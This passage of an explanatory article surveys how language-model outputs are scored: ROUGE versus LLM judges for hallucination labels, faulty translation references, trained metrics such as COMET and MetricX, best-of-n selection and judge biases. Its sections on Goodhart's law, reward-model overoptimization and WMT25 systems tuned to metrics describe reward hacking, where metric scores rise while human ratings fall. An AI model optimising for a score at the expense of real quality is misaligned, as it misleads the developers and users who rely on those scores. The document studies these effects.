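For this task, *HalluScan* (2026) defines precision as the share of flagged answers that really are hallucinated. Recall is the share of hallucinated answers that get flagged. Measured against the people's verdicts, ROUGE and the judge had the same recall, 0.957, but precision was 0.401 for ROUGE and 0.736 for the judge. Agreement with the people was 0.142 for ROUGE and 0.723 for the judge.

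The paper reports only these rates, but one set of counts reproduces all of them if the agreement figures are Cohen's kappa. People would have marked 70 answers wrong and 130 right. ROUGE and the judge would each have flagged 67 of the wrong answers as wrong, but ROUGE would also have flagged 100 of the right answers, and the judge 24. On these counts, the judge is much better than ROUGE but still rejects nearly one in five correct answers.

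The body text of *The Illusion of Progress* twice describes ROUGE as having high precision but missing many hallucinations. The table shows the reverse, and the abstract and the accuracy figures elsewhere in the paper agree with the table. ROUGE passed only 7.8% of Mistral's NQ-Open answers, while the judge passed 39.0%, so ROUGE's main fault on these answers is flagging too many as hallucinations.

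The sample also makes ROUGE look worse than it usually is, because the researchers deliberately included answers on which ROUGE and the judge disagreed. The sample can't consist entirely of such conflicts, although an appendix describes it that way, because two sets of labels that always disagree could not both catch 95.7% of the wrong answers. But it has more conflicts than a random sample would. Measured against the judge's labels on all the answers, ROUGE's precision was 0.63 for Mistral and 0.73 for Llama. ROUGE therefore does better on ordinary answers than 0.401 suggests, although the higher figures rely on the judge's labels, which contain mistakes.

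### Why length matters so much

The formula for F1 explains most of this. One question in the study asks when *Pride and Prejudice* was written, and the reference is "1813". The model answered with a twelve-word sentence that named Jane Austen and ended with the right year. It shares one word with the reference, so its F1 is 2/(12 + 1), or 0.15, and ROUGE labels it a hallucination. An answer that contains the whole reference fails the 0.3 threshold if it is more than about 5.7 times as long, so with a one-word reference, a correct answer fails if it has six or more words.

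Wrong answers can also pass. Asked how many episodes were in a season of a television series, a model answered "23 episodes", while the reference was "24 episodes". Half the words match, so F1 is 0.5 and the answer passes. Janiak and colleagues found that ROUGE's most frequent error was penalizing long answers, even though the prompt asked the models to be as brief as possible.

ROUGE therefore often labels an answer wrong just because it is long, and any detector whose scores rise with length will appear to predict such labels well. Eigenscore correlated with answer length at 0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral, and its AUROC fell considerably when the labels changed. Length doesn't explain every result, however. Perplexity correlated with length at 0.84 for Llama, yet its average AUROC barely changed.

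Length can easily inflate a result. When the researchers repeated sentences in the models' answers, which made the answers longer without changing any fact, AUROC on NQ-Open rose from 0.852 to 0.935 after one repetition and to 0.964 after four. The detector was apparently perplexity, since two of the three starting values match those for perplexity. The third, for SQuAD, is 0.842, but the main table gives perplexity 0.516 there. If 0.842 is right, perplexity rather than Eigenscore was the best real detector for Mistral under ROUGE, although answer length alone would still have beaten it.

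Length is of some use as a warning sign, because wrong answers tend to be longer. With the judge's labels, it still had an AUROC of about 0.64 on both models, better than three of the six detectors for Llama and four of the six for Mistral. ROUGE labels hid the fact that some complicated detectors do no better than a word count, so their extra complexity is not justified.

*Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) independently found the same fault, with eight detectors, four models and four datasets. It also showed that labelling errors unrelated to a detector's scores push its AUROC towards 0.5 but favour no detector over another. If the errors and the scores both depend on something else, such as length, the ranking of detectors is biased, and labelling more answers won't fix it.

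Earlier researchers had used ROUGE thresholds anywhere from 0.1 to 1.0. Santilli and colleagues tested seven ways of labelling answers against human verdicts on 450 answers. For ROUGE-L F1, agreement with the human verdicts depended heavily on the threshold. The LLM judges agreed best with people, followed by ROUGE-L recall with a threshold of 1, which accepts an answer only if it contains every word of the reference in order, whatever else it says. This rule accepts the sentence about Jane Austen and rejects the dangerous ibuprofen answer, but it also rejects the safe ibuprofen answer. A model could exploit it by listing several guesses. Detectors that used only length did about as well as the sophisticated ones under most of the overlap metrics, but came last under the LLM judges.

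Some later work checks for this problem. *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) divides its answers into four equal groups by length and reports AUROC within each. Its detector scored between 0.955 and 0.980, ahead of an external judge in every group. It also scored higher on the longest tenth of answers, 0.865 to 0.803, but that group had only 31 answers, too few to tell the two apart. Comparing answers of similar length takes little extra work and would have exposed the problem with ROUGE labels years earlier.

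### The same error when choosing a model or a prompt

The accuracy tables in *The Illusion of Progress* show that ROUGE would also have misled someone choosing between the two models, a more common decision for end users than choosing a hallucination detector. When the prompt included five example questions with short answers, Llama's accuracy on NQ-Open was 28.1% and Mistral's was 20.9% according to ROUGE, but 29.2% and 35.8% according to the judge. The order also reversed on the other two datasets, though the judge's gap on TriviaQA was only 0.3 points.

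A developer choosing a prompt for Llama would have had a similar problem. Adding the five examples raised its NQ-Open accuracy from 24.2% to 28.1% according to ROUGE, but lowered it from 43.2% to 29.2% according to the judge. The examples taught the model to give short answers, which ROUGE scores more generously. The examples also raised refusals from 139 to 692, an increase equal to 15% of the questions and enough to account for the whole fall in the judge's figure. Whether the new prompt is worse depends on the end user. Someone who would rather see "I don't know" than a wrong answer might prefer it, and neither accuracy figure reflects that preference.

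### When the reference is wrong

The judge in that study was given the same references as ROUGE, so a faulty reference could cause errors in both. Some references are wrong from the start, and others go out of date. For example, once the prime minister changes, a stored answer to "Who is the prime minister?" will penalise models that answer correctly.

In translation, many references are now worse than the outputs they are used to grade. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) collects results from WMT, whose annotators mark errors in the human reference as well as in the machine translations. In 2022 and 2023, the human reference had the best score in five of six language pairs. In 2024, it came first in none of three. It ranked second of 15 for Japanese–Chinese and eighth of 15 for English–Spanish, and the two references for English–German ranked sixth and ninth of 19. Depending on the language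 pair and year, between 19% and 87% of the reference passages contained at least one marked error, although some of that spread reflects how strict the annotators were.

For English–Spanish, the reference had an average of 0.55 error points per passage, against 0.12 for GPT-4's translation. An overlap metric still gives the reference a perfect score, so a system that translates as well as GPT-4 did can raise its score only by writing more like the weaker reference.

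Kim and colleagues also damaged good references to see which metrics would be affected. They took 705 English passages with professionally edited translations into German, Chinese and Korean, and made seven kinds of damaged copies of the translations, with faults such as typing errors, added sentences or reversed negations. They then ranked nine translation systems using the clean references and again using the damaged ones, and counted how many of the 36 pairs of systems changed order.

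For five kinds of damage, at most two pairs changed. The table shows the other two kinds, swapping names for other names and replacing the reference with a translation into the wrong language. The only pure overlap metric in the study is chrF, which compares runs of characters. The other metrics, except BERTScore, are models trained to score translations. The study did not test BLEU or ROUGE.

| Metric | Pairs reversed by swapped names (German, Chinese, Korean) | Pairs reversed by wrong language (German, Chinese, Korean) |
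|---|---|---|
| chrF | 7, 8, 6 | 0, 0, 1 |
| BERTScore | 6, 7, 5 | 1, 0, 1 |
| UniTE | 4, 5, 4 | 3, 4, 3 |
| XCOMET-XXL | 2, 3, 2 | 3, 4, 3 |
| MetricX-24-XXL | 2, 3, 1 | 3, 3, 4 |

Wrong names in the references appear to reverse up to 8 of 36 comparisons between systems, but some of these reversals may come from other changes to the wording. With swapped names, chrF scores rose by an average of 43 points on a 100-point scale. Changing a few names in a reference should instead slightly reduce its overlap with a translation that has the right names. The paper's own example suggests an explanation, because the wording of the German reference with the swapped name differs from the clean one throughout, not only in the name.

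The stable rankings are strange too. For German, the wrong-language references were in Chinese or Korean, which have little in common with a German translation beyond digits and a few names. Yet chrF put the nine systems in exactly the same order as before. Rankings also held when the reference was a neighbouring passage from the same document. Unless something went wrong in the experiment, chrF's ranking of these systems can't have depended much on whether they translated each passage correctly.

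Kim and colleagues also studied naturally occurring errors. For 288 English–German passages where one human translation had no marked errors, they scored that translation against the other human translation. The average chrF score was 59.9 when the other translation also had no marked errors and 52.2 when it did. The faulty references don't explain the whole gap, because a trained metric that uses no reference also gave lower scores to the second group. The paper's firmest result is still WMT's own error counts, which can be interpreted without an experiment. When a reference is worse than the best outputs, similarity to it is a poor target.

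### Long answers to open questions

The answers so far have been single facts or translations, which have a fairly narrow range of good wordings. Aledhari, Aledhari and colleagues (2026), in *Response drift across frontier large language models*, studied open questions on subjects from coding to ethics. Forty-seven people rated responses from ten commercial models to 62 questions, which gave 29,140 ratings. They scored from 1 to 5 how faithfully each response preserved the content of a reference answer that experts had written and checked. The researchers converted these scores to a deviation from 0 to 100%, where 100% means completely unfaithful.

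Word overlap had a weak correlation of 0.118 with deviation, and it was in the wrong direction, since responses that shared more words with the reference got slightly worse ratings. The test should have favored overlap, because people were judging closeness to the reference, which is what overlap is meant to measure. A composite of several automatic similarity measures had a correlation of 0.134 and accounted for less than 2% of the variation in the ratings. Claude's average deviation was 47.0% and ChatGPT's was 80.4%, but ChatGPT had the higher word overlap, 0.312 against 0.286.

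These ratings are hard to reconcile with what the models could do in early 2026. Eight of the ten models averaged below 2 out of 5, which the rating guide describes as missing the substance of the reference, and they did nearly as badly on mathematics as on anything else. Each participant had also collected the responses from the models' websites before rating them, so some may have remembered which model wrote which response. And a response can be correct and useful but unlike the reference. The study is decent evidence that overlap fails to predict how people judge resemblance between long texts. It can't show how well either measure predicts usefulness, because nobody rated usefulness.

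### Where overlap still works

Word overlap works best when there are only a few ways to write a correct answer. If the task is to give a total, a date, a product code or one of four options, exact match measures nearly what the end user needs. The developer still has to tell the model which format to use and extract the answer from any surrounding text. Otherwise, "1,200" and "1200 euros" count as different answers, and the score partly measures formatting.

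The hallucination study offers some support for this. Without examples in the prompt, ROUGE separated answers the judge called right from those it called wrong with an AUROC of 0.88 for Llama and 0.83 for Mistral. With five short example answers, these rose to 0.92 and 0.88. The gap between the two sets of detector results also shrank, particularly for Llama, where perplexity ranked first in both. But the metric has to suit the answers. Even with the examples, BLEU's AUROC for Llama was only 0.54, barely better than guessing, probably because BLEU counts matching runs of up to four words and an answer like "William Shakespeare" has only two.

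Overlap is also useful for regression checks, which are quick tests of whether a change has broken a system. The developer saves the current outputs for a few hundred requests, changes the prompt or the model, and compares the new outputs with the saved ones. The saved outputs serve as the reference, so the reference doesn't have to be correct. A person can first read the outputs with the lowest overlap, since those have changed most. Because a language model can word the same answer differently each time, the developer should first run the unchanged system twice to see how much overlap to expect.

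Such a check can easily miss a small change with serious consequences. If an update dropped "do not" from the ibuprofen instruction, ROUGE-L would still be 0.875, and the output would be near the bottom of the list to review. Instructions like that need a separate test for critical words such as "do not".

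## Metrics trained on human ratings, and systems tuned to them

Word-overlap metrics underrate good outputs that use different words from the reference. Instead of counting shared words, a trained metric uses a neural network to predict the rating a person would give. Translation has the most developed trained metrics, because WMT collects new human ratings every year. Researchers train metrics on the older ratings and test them on the newest.

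### Where the ratings come from

In an older protocol, direct assessment, people gave each translation a score from 0 to 100. In two newer ones, they look for errors first. Under Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), professional translators mark every faulty stretch of text, assign the error a category such as mistranslation or grammar, and rate it minor or major. A formula then calculates the score, usually by subtracting 1 point for each minor error and 5 for each major one, so a translation with two minor errors and one major error gets −7.

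Error Span Annotation (ESA) is quicker. Annotators mark minor and major errors without categories, then score the whole passage themselves from 0 to 100, where 33 means "flawed" and 66 means "good". In 2025, WMT used ESA for 14 of the 16 language pairs that people rated, and MQM for the other two.

These ratings can be hasty. In *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2026) had 13 professional linguists re-mark the errors in English–Russian translations from WMT's 2024 competition, without time pressure. The linguists spent a median of 6.3 minutes on each passage and marked an average of 4.66 errors, while WMT's annotators had spent 34 seconds and marked 0.65. The linguists used a more detailed protocol, but that explains only part of the gap. A third group, who used ESA as WMT's annotators had and weren't required to have a background in translation,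 took 2.5 minutes and marked 3.34 errors. A metric trained on the WMT ratings may therefore learn to overlook many errors that a professional would mark.

### Three texts in, one score out

COMET takes the source text, the translation to be scored and a reference translation. A language model trained on text in about a hundred languages turns each one into a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists, even across languages. Further layers of the network compare the lists and return a single score. During training, the network predicts a score for a translation that people have already rated, and an algorithm adjusts the network slightly to bring the prediction closer to the rating. After many thousands of examples, the network can score translations that nobody has rated. COMET-22, released in 2022, was trained mainly on direct assessments that WMT collected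 from 2017 to 2019, according to Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*.

CometKiwi, a relative of COMET, compares the output with only the source, so it can score translations in a live product, where no reference exists. xCOMET also marks the parts of a translation it identifies as wrong and labels each one minor, major or critical. MetricX, from Google, predicts a penalty from 0 for a perfect translation to 25 for a very bad one. Its 2025 version starts from a language model with 12 billion parameters and is trained first on direct assessments, then on a mixture of direct assessments and MQM scores.

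An annotator would normally mark a missing "not" as a major error, so a trained metric could learn that one small word can matter more than the rest of the sentence. BLEU and ROUGE don't account for this.

### How well the scores agree with people

Lavie and colleagues report the results of 48 metrics at WMT25. The table shows averages over the 14 language pairs with reference translations. The system-level figure is a form of pairwise accuracy that also rewards a metric when its scores separate two systems with about the same statistical confidence as the human ratings. The segment-level figure is based on comparisons between translations of the same passage. It gives credit for correctly predicting a tie, so guessing would not give 0.5. YiSi-1 matches words by meaning, much as BERTScore does.

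| Metric | System level | Segment level |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 as an LLM judge | 0.849 | 0.489 |
| YiSi-1 | 0.791 | 0.558 |
| chrF | 0.789 | 0.554 |
| BLEU | 0.770 | 0.543 |
| MetricX-25 | 0.711 | 0.530 |
| COMET-22 | 0.709 | 0.539 |
| CometKiwi-22 | 0.526 | 0.484 |
| Baseline that sees only the source | 0.509 | 0.193 |

At both levels, the trained metrics surprisingly did worse than chrF, a plain overlap metric, even though trained metrics had performed well in recent years. CometKiwi scored only slightly better than a baseline that doesn't use the translation as input and so can't distinguish between systems. Lavie and colleagues suggest possible causes: the organisers had chosen difficult source texts, the passages were longer and fewer than before, and the languages and translation quality varied more.

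Human disagreement also limits these figures, by amounts that vary widely between languages. For *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) had all the annotators for a language rate the same set of translations. The average correlation between two annotators was 0.23 for English–Chinese and 0.96 for English–Egyptian Arabic.

For 2026, the organisers changed the segment-level measure. *Hy-MT3* calls the new measure Pairwise Difference Pearson, which suggests that it accounts for how much two translations differ in quality as well as which one is better. Human rating methods are changing too, and *Contrastive ESA* (2026) describes a version of ESA in which people rate several translations at once.

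Trained metrics are little help to a user who wants to know which of two translations is better. *In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, September 2026) applied three of them, without reference translations, to 25,824 translations that people had rated for WMT25, from 37 systems and seven language pairs. On single passages, MetricX-24 agreed with the human preference 58.3% of the time, CometKiwi-XL 56.6% and xCOMET-XL 55.9%. If metric scores and human ratings are jointly normal with correlation ρ, the rate of agreement is ½ + arcsin(ρ)/π, so these figures correspond to correlations of only about 0.18 to 0.26.

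Averaging scores over each system's outputs helped less than it would have if the metrics' errors were random. Kendall's tau at the system level was 0.29 for MetricX, 0.17 for CometKiwi and 0.12 for xCOMET, which means they ordered between 56% and 65% of system pairs correctly. This suggests that the metrics consistently score some systems higher than others for reasons other than quality.

Kanojia and colleagues also found that xCOMET marked 6.77 errors per paragraph, while a human annotator marked 0.72. They treat the extra marks as false alarms. Some could be real errors that hurried annotators missed, since the linguists in the English–Russian study found seven times as many errors as WMT's annotators had. But the number of errors xCOMET marked correlated only weakly (−0.14) with people's ratings, so it is a poor guide to quality even if some of the extra errors are real.

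### Long texts and easy texts

One consistent error is to give longer translations lower scores even when the added text is correct. *Penalizing Length* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, October 2025) tested this on professionally edited translations, which were assumed to contain no errors. It scored the first segment of each document, then the first two together, and so on up to five. Going from one segment to five lowered MetricX-24's score by 4.0 to 8.0 points on a 100-point scale, and CometKiwi's by 1.5 to 5.6, depending on the language. All four LLM judges in the study also gave the longer texts lower scores.

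The researchers traced MetricX's bias against long texts to its training data, which has few long examples without errors. The network seems to have learned that long texts usually contain errors. A simple correction for length during training largely removed the bias, but using a larger network did not reliably reduce it.

This bias matters most when comparing scores across different texts, for example to filter training data or to decide which documents a human translator should check. It has less effect on comparisons between two translations of the same text. Zhang and colleagues tested this with 1,759 pairs of translations that differed in length but that two professionals had judged equally good. An unbiased metric would favor the shorter translation half the time. MetricX favored it 56.4% of the time for translations out of English and 51.9% for translations into English, while CometKiwi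 favored it 50.4% and 60.4% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as an LLM judge, favored it only about 41% of the time. A developer who switches from a trained metric to a judge may therefore see longer translations win without any change in quality.

Easy test sets also restrict the range of scores, because nearly every system does well on them. For the news, social media and speech parts of the 2025 test, Kocmi and colleagues therefore chose the texts that a model predicted, from the source alone, would be hardest to translate. They had too few stories to do the same for fiction. For English–Chinese, the best system averaged 98.3 out of 100 on fiction and 83.7 on speech. The fiction score leaves hardly any room for a better system to score higher. It may also be a poor measure of what a reader of fiction wants, because a translation with no marked errors can still lose the author's voice,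 as the organisers point out.

Kanojia and colleagues took the translation that people had rated highest for each of 1,409 WMT25 passages and correlated three metrics' scores with those ratings. The correlation was 0.495 for MetricX, 0.166 for xCOMET and 0.071 for CometKiwi. Part of MetricX's correlation may reflect differences between languages, because the passages seem to have been pooled from seven language pairs, and the two with the lowest human ratings, Estonian and Icelandic, also had the worst average MetricX scores. When Kanojia and colleagues scored a much wider pool of 2026 translations, the three metrics agreed closely with one another, mostly because they all separated usable translations from broken ones.

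### Picking the best of several outputs

Developers also use metrics to improve the output. A system can write several translations of the same text, score each one and show the user the one with the highest score. Other developers use the metric as a reward in training, so that the system learns to write output that scores well. Both approaches are common. As examples of the first, 11 of the 36 teams at WMT25 chose the candidate that was most similar on average to the others, usually as measured by a metric, and nine chose or filtered candidates with metrics that need no reference translation.

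The simplest version, best-of-n, has a neat mathematical description. Let M be the metric's score and Q the true quality of the possible translations of one text, each scaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the two are jointly normal with correlation ρ, then

Q = ρM + √(1 − ρ²) × ε

where ε is the part of quality that the metric can't see. It is random, averages 0 and is independent of M. The system draws n translations and picks the one with the highest M. Call the expected value of that highest score E[max]. The choice depends only on M, so it reveals nothing about ε, which still averages 0 for the winner. On average, therefore,

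gain in metric score = E[max]

gain in true quality = ρ × E[max]

For 16 candidates, E[max] is 1.77, so choosing the candidate with the highest metric score raises that score by an average of 1.77 standard deviations. If the metric's correlation with true quality is 0.5, true quality rises by an average of 0.88 standard deviations. The last column of the table uses a correlation of 0.2, which is within the range implied by the 56–58% accuracy above.

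| Candidates (n) | Gain in metric score | Gain in quality, ρ = 0.5 | Gain in quality, ρ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.28 | 0.11 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 0.88 | 0.35 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.25 | 0.50 |

Under these assumptions, selection always helps the user a little, but the metric overstates the improvement by a factor of two in one case and five in the other. A developer who reports the metric's gain as the gain in quality makes a large error, even though nobody has cheated and the metric is no worse than before. Adding candidates also never hurts, but that result depends heavily on assuming a normal distribution.

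### When selection finds the metric's errors

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse once a government uses them for control. He was writing about monetary policy, but people now apply "Goodhart's law" to any measure that becomes a target.

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton studied the language model version in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). A reward model is a trained metric for chatbots. It learns from people's choices between pairs of answers. Constantly asking people for new ratings would have cost too much, so a large reward model played the part of the human raters, and smaller ones learned from its verdicts. The researchers then selected or trained outputs with the small models and watched the large model's score, which rose at first and then, under enough pressure, fell. For best-of-n, the curve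 fitted

gain in quality = d(α − βd), where d² = ln n − (n − 1)/n

Here d measures how far selection moves the outputs from what the model would normally write, and α and β are constants for a given reward model. Quality peaks at d = α/(2β). In the jointly normal case, the gain in quality divided by d stays between 1.28ρ and 1.33ρ for any n from 2 to 1,000, so β is practically zero and there is no peak. A positive β therefore reflects errors that become more common as the metric's score rises, which the jointly normal case leaves out.

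Suppose that one candidate translation in a hundred has a fault that the metric always rewards with the highest score. A system that writes only one translation shows the user such a fault 1% of the time. A system that picks the highest-scoring of 16 candidates does so 15% of the time, and with 100 candidates the figure is 63%. The average metric score of the translations shown rises as the number of candidates grows.

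While preparing references for WMT26, Kanojia and colleagues generated up to 26 translations of each of 3,277 documents and picked the one with the best average rank under MetricX and CometKiwi. A language-identification program flagged 154 of the winners as being in the wrong language. Nine of those were Indonesian texts misidentified as Malay, but the other 145 appear to be real errors. For Kazakh, 54 of 198 winners were in the wrong language, nearly all of them in Russian. A Kazakh reader who knows no Russian could not read these, but the metrics ranked them above correct translations because the Russian was fluent and matched the meaning of the source.

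To fix this, the researchers subtracted a penalty from the score of any candidate that the program classified as being in the wrong language, and no wrong-language candidates won after that. The penalty made the average MetricX score only 0.05 points worse on its 25-point scale.

Human ratings later showed that MetricX had often scored the weaker translation higher, a problem the penalty had not fixed. People rated the selected translations within two points of the strongest WMT26 systems when they came from a leading general-purpose model, but 14 to 17 points lower when they came from a specialised open translation model. The texts were about equally hard, since Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 82.8 on one group and 82.5 on the other. Kanojia and colleagues warn that some of the candidate systems may have been tuned on the same family of metrics.

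### Automatic and human rankings at WMT25

WMT25 is a larger test, because its organisers published an automatic ranking months before the human one. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025), in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, combined MetricX, xCOMET and CometKiwi with two LLM judges, and warned that systems optimised for such metrics could have inflated scores. The table compares the two rankings for some of the systems that moved furthest. It counts only the 18 machine systems that people rated in each language pair and orders them by average human score.

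| English to | System | Automatic place | Human place | Human score (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egyptian Arabic | Shy-hunyuan-MT | 1 | joint 12 | 3.2 |
| Egyptian Arabic | Wenyiil | 2 | joint 16 | 1.4 |
| Egyptian Arabic | GPT-4.1 | 10 | 1 | 77.0 |
| Egyptian Arabic | Command A | 15 | 2 | 74.0 |
| Japanese | Shy-hunyuan-MT | 1 | 7 | 79.9 |
| Japanese | In2x | 2 | 12 | 77.8 |
| Japanese | Mistral Medium | 10 | 3 | 84.8 |
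| Italian | Laniqo | 10 | 18 | 53.4 |

Shy-hunyuan-MT, a small system from Tencent, came first in the automatic ranking for 15 of the 16 language pairs that people rated. By average human score, it was the best machine system only for Korean. Its developers had used a larger version of xCOMET and an LLM judge as rewards in training, and the official findings suggest this may explain the gap. Gemini 2.5 Pro came first in the automatic ranking only for Bhojpuri, but it was in the top group for 14 pairs in the human ratings.

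Shy-hunyuan-MT was still a good system despite the tuning. It came second among the machine systems for Chinese, Russian and Czech, and did better than much larger models in several languages. In those cases, the automatic ranking put the wrong system first, but a user who followed it would still have got a good one.

For Egyptian Arabic, however, many systems wrote Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written language, and the annotators scored them close to zero. Metrics that receive no information about the target language can't detect this error. One of the LLM judges, GPT-4.1, was told the target language and ranked Gemini and itself highest, but it still gave Shy-hunyuan-MT 75 out of 100, where people gave it 3.2. These falls reflect the metrics' failure to detect the wrong variety of Arabic more than the effect of tuning.

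Laniqo is the clearest sign that tuning to metrics can make translations worse for users. Its developers started from EuroLLM-9B, trained it further and used metrics to choose among its translations. The organisers also tested EuroLLM-9B itself, with a generic prompt that may have put it at a disadvantage. For English–Italian, Laniqo had the highest xCOMET score of any system, 0.63 against EuroLLM-9B's 0.509, and both LLM judges and MetricX also rated it above EuroLLM-9B. People rated Laniqo lower, at 53.4 against 56.6, and the difference was statistically significant. This isn't a controlled experiment, because Laniqo's extra training also changed the model in other ways. Still, every automatic score improved while the human rating fell, the pattern that Gao and colleagues had produced in the laboratory.

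### Metric interference and remedies

Researchers call it metric interference when a developer tunes a system with one metric, then evaluates it with the same metric or a related one. *Adding Chocolate to Mint* (Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2025) found that keeping a second metric for the evaluation is often not enough, because tuning on one trained metric also distorts the scores of others. Such metrics learn from much the same ratings and tend to make the same mistakes. Tuning a chatbot to its users' approval has a similar effect on approval ratings.

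Interference also makes the metrics look worse. Lavie and colleagues recalculated the WMT25 results for a selected set of systems to see how much systems that "hill-climb" metrics had affected the results. COMET-22's system-level accuracy rose from 0.709 to 0.770 and MetricX-25's from 0.711 to 0.756, while chrF's hardly changed, from 0.789 to 0.786. Part of chrF's lead over the trained metrics therefore seems to exist because few developers now tune for it, and it would probably lose this advantage if they did. For now, a large gain on a trained metric with no change in chrF is a reason to have people read some of the outputs.

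Asking a judge to compare translations can help more than switching to a different metric. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (Wu, Troshin and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of picking the best of eight translations, using texts and human ratings from WMT25. For English–Chinese, six trained metrics found the best translation between 14% and 18% of the time, while guessing would find it about 12.5% of the time. The paper also tested a tournament in which an LLM judge saw two translations at a time and chose the better one. The judge saw each pair twice, in opposite orders, because judges often favour whichever translation comes first. The translation with the best record won.

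With Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge, the tournament found the best translation only 20% of the time for Chinese and 36% for Russian. Its Kendall's tau with the human ratings was 0.22 for Chinese and 0.31 for Russian, against 0.05 and 0.09 for the best trained metric. Direct comparison probably helps because the judge only has to detect a difference between two texts and doesn't need a consistent scale for all of them. But the tournament needs 56 comparisons for eight translations, while a trained metric needs eight scores.

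Selection can also affect an evaluation through its references. Kanojia and colleagues built references for WMT26 with a method that needs no human translator, and chrF scores against them ranked 30 systems about as well as scores against a human translation did (tau of 0.83 versus 0.82). But GPT-5.5, which had written 23% of the references, got the highest chrF score and came only eighth in the human ratings. Someone choosing a system by those scores would have picked GPT-5.5 partly because its translations resembled references it had written.

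LLM judges have the same problem when they become training targets. *North Small Translate* (Kocmi, Bérard and colleagues, 2026) describes a translation model from the company Cohere that was trained in five stages, one of which used an LLM judge's score as the reward. That stage barely changed the average quality score, from 80.1 to 80.0, and made translations worse in a few languages with little training data. The team attributes the decline to the judge's weakness in those languages. A short final stage aimed at these faults raised the average to 81.8. All of these averages also come from an LLM judge, so human ratings would be a better test of whether the final stage worked.

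## Language models as judges

To set up an LLM judge, a developer only has to write a prompt that describes a good answer in ordinary language, whereas a trained metric needs thousands of human ratings before it can score anything.

### From prompt to score

A judge's prompt normally contains the user's request, the output to grade, the qualities to look for and the form the verdict should take. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) told each judge that it was an expert US physician and showed it eight answers to a clinician's question. They asked it to score the answers from 0 to 5 on accuracy, clinical utility, source quality, verifiability and completeness, then rank them from best to worst.

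A judge can grade one answer at a time or compare several answers to the same request. Single grades let a developer compare today's version of a system with one from March, but only if the judge's grading standard hasn't changed. Comparing answers directly avoids this problem, but the result depends on the other system, and a mediocre system can easily win 80% of comparisons against a bad one. With either method, the developer can give the judge a rubric, which is a written list of criteria, or a reference, which is a stored answer. With a reference, the judge decides whether an answer agrees with the stored one instead of whether it is right.

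The final score is usually an average of grades, a pass rate or a win rate. Some researchers instead calculate it from the judge model's probabilities, without using the written verdict. Narayanan took the probability that the model assigned to each digit from 1 to 5 and calculated the weighted average. If the model assigns a summary probabilities of 0.3 for a 3, 0.6 for a 4 and 0.1 for a 5, the score is 3.8. Using only the most likely digit would give a 4 to this summary and to many slightly better or worse ones.

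Language model judges replaced word-overlap metrics for open-ended text because such text has no small set of good answers to compare outputs against. Researchers previously had people compare outputs in pairs, but Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) point out in *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* that this was slow, expensive and hard to reproduce. When researchers re-scored the hallucination detectors, a judge agreed with people far more than ROUGE did, even on short factual answers.

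Oliva, Correia and colleagues reviewed the research in *The Illusion of a Perfect Metric* (2025) and found that language model judges usually correlate better with human ratings than older metrics do, but that the correlations are often low to moderate and vary a good deal. Rewording the prompt can change a judge's scores even when the new wording asks about the same quality. Asking the judge to explain its rating tends to improve agreement with people.

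### Order of presentation

A judge that compares two answers should pick the same one whichever comes first. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) tested four judges on 1,200 pairs each, in both orders. When the judges had to choose a winner, GPT-OSS-120b reversed its verdict on 24% of pairs and DeepSeek-V3.1 on 53%.

A judge shown the same two answers in both orders may reverse its verdict even if order has no effect, because an unsure judge may choose differently the second time. If it picks a given answer with probability p regardless of order, its two verdicts differ with probability 2p(1 − p), which is never more than 50%. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) found reversals on 55.4% of pairs across four families of older open models, and on 78.8% for Gemma 2. Both rates are above 50%, so order must have decided many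 of those verdicts.

Stronger judges mostly show less position bias. *Reliability without Validity* had judges compare chatbot answers and measured how far the share of verdicts for the first answer was from one half. The gap was 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, a small model, but only 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.004 for Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-5.4, which is newer than Gemini 2.5 Pro, still had a gap of 0.083. A judge can also show little bias on one kind of text and a lot on another. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a modest gap of 0.041 on the chatbot answers. But when the same model judged pairs of summaries in both orders, *BayesJudge* (2026) found 794 pairs for which it chose whichever summary came second each time, and only one for which it chose whichever came first.

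Rerunning the judge with the inputs in the same order won't reveal order bias. Of the 21 judges, Qwen 3 8B had the largest order bias and also the most repeatable verdicts.

The usual remedy for order bias is to ask the judge twice, once in each order, and record a tie if the verdicts conflict. Awuni and colleagues note that this cancels the bias but also discards any real preference the judge had on those pairs. According to *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), order bias is strongest when the two answers are close in quality, so a developer choosing between two good versions will lose the most real preferences. Grading against a rubric doesn't entirely avoid the problem, since *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that judges favour score options at particular positions in the list.

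### Length and style

Early judges had a reputation for rewarding long answers. *Reliability without Validity* reports a correlation of less than 0.011 between the difference in answer length and the verdict for all 21 judges, and concludes that the bias has fallen substantially since 2023. A correlation this low is somewhat suspicious, because longer answers are often better and even a perfect judge would normally show some correlation. The study also used only one prompt.

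Other evidence is less reassuring. In the translation study by Zhang and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash tended to favour the longer of two equally good translations. Ansari and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment by Alvarez-Arenas and colleagues in which long medical answers got high scores even when the researchers paired them with unrelated questions.

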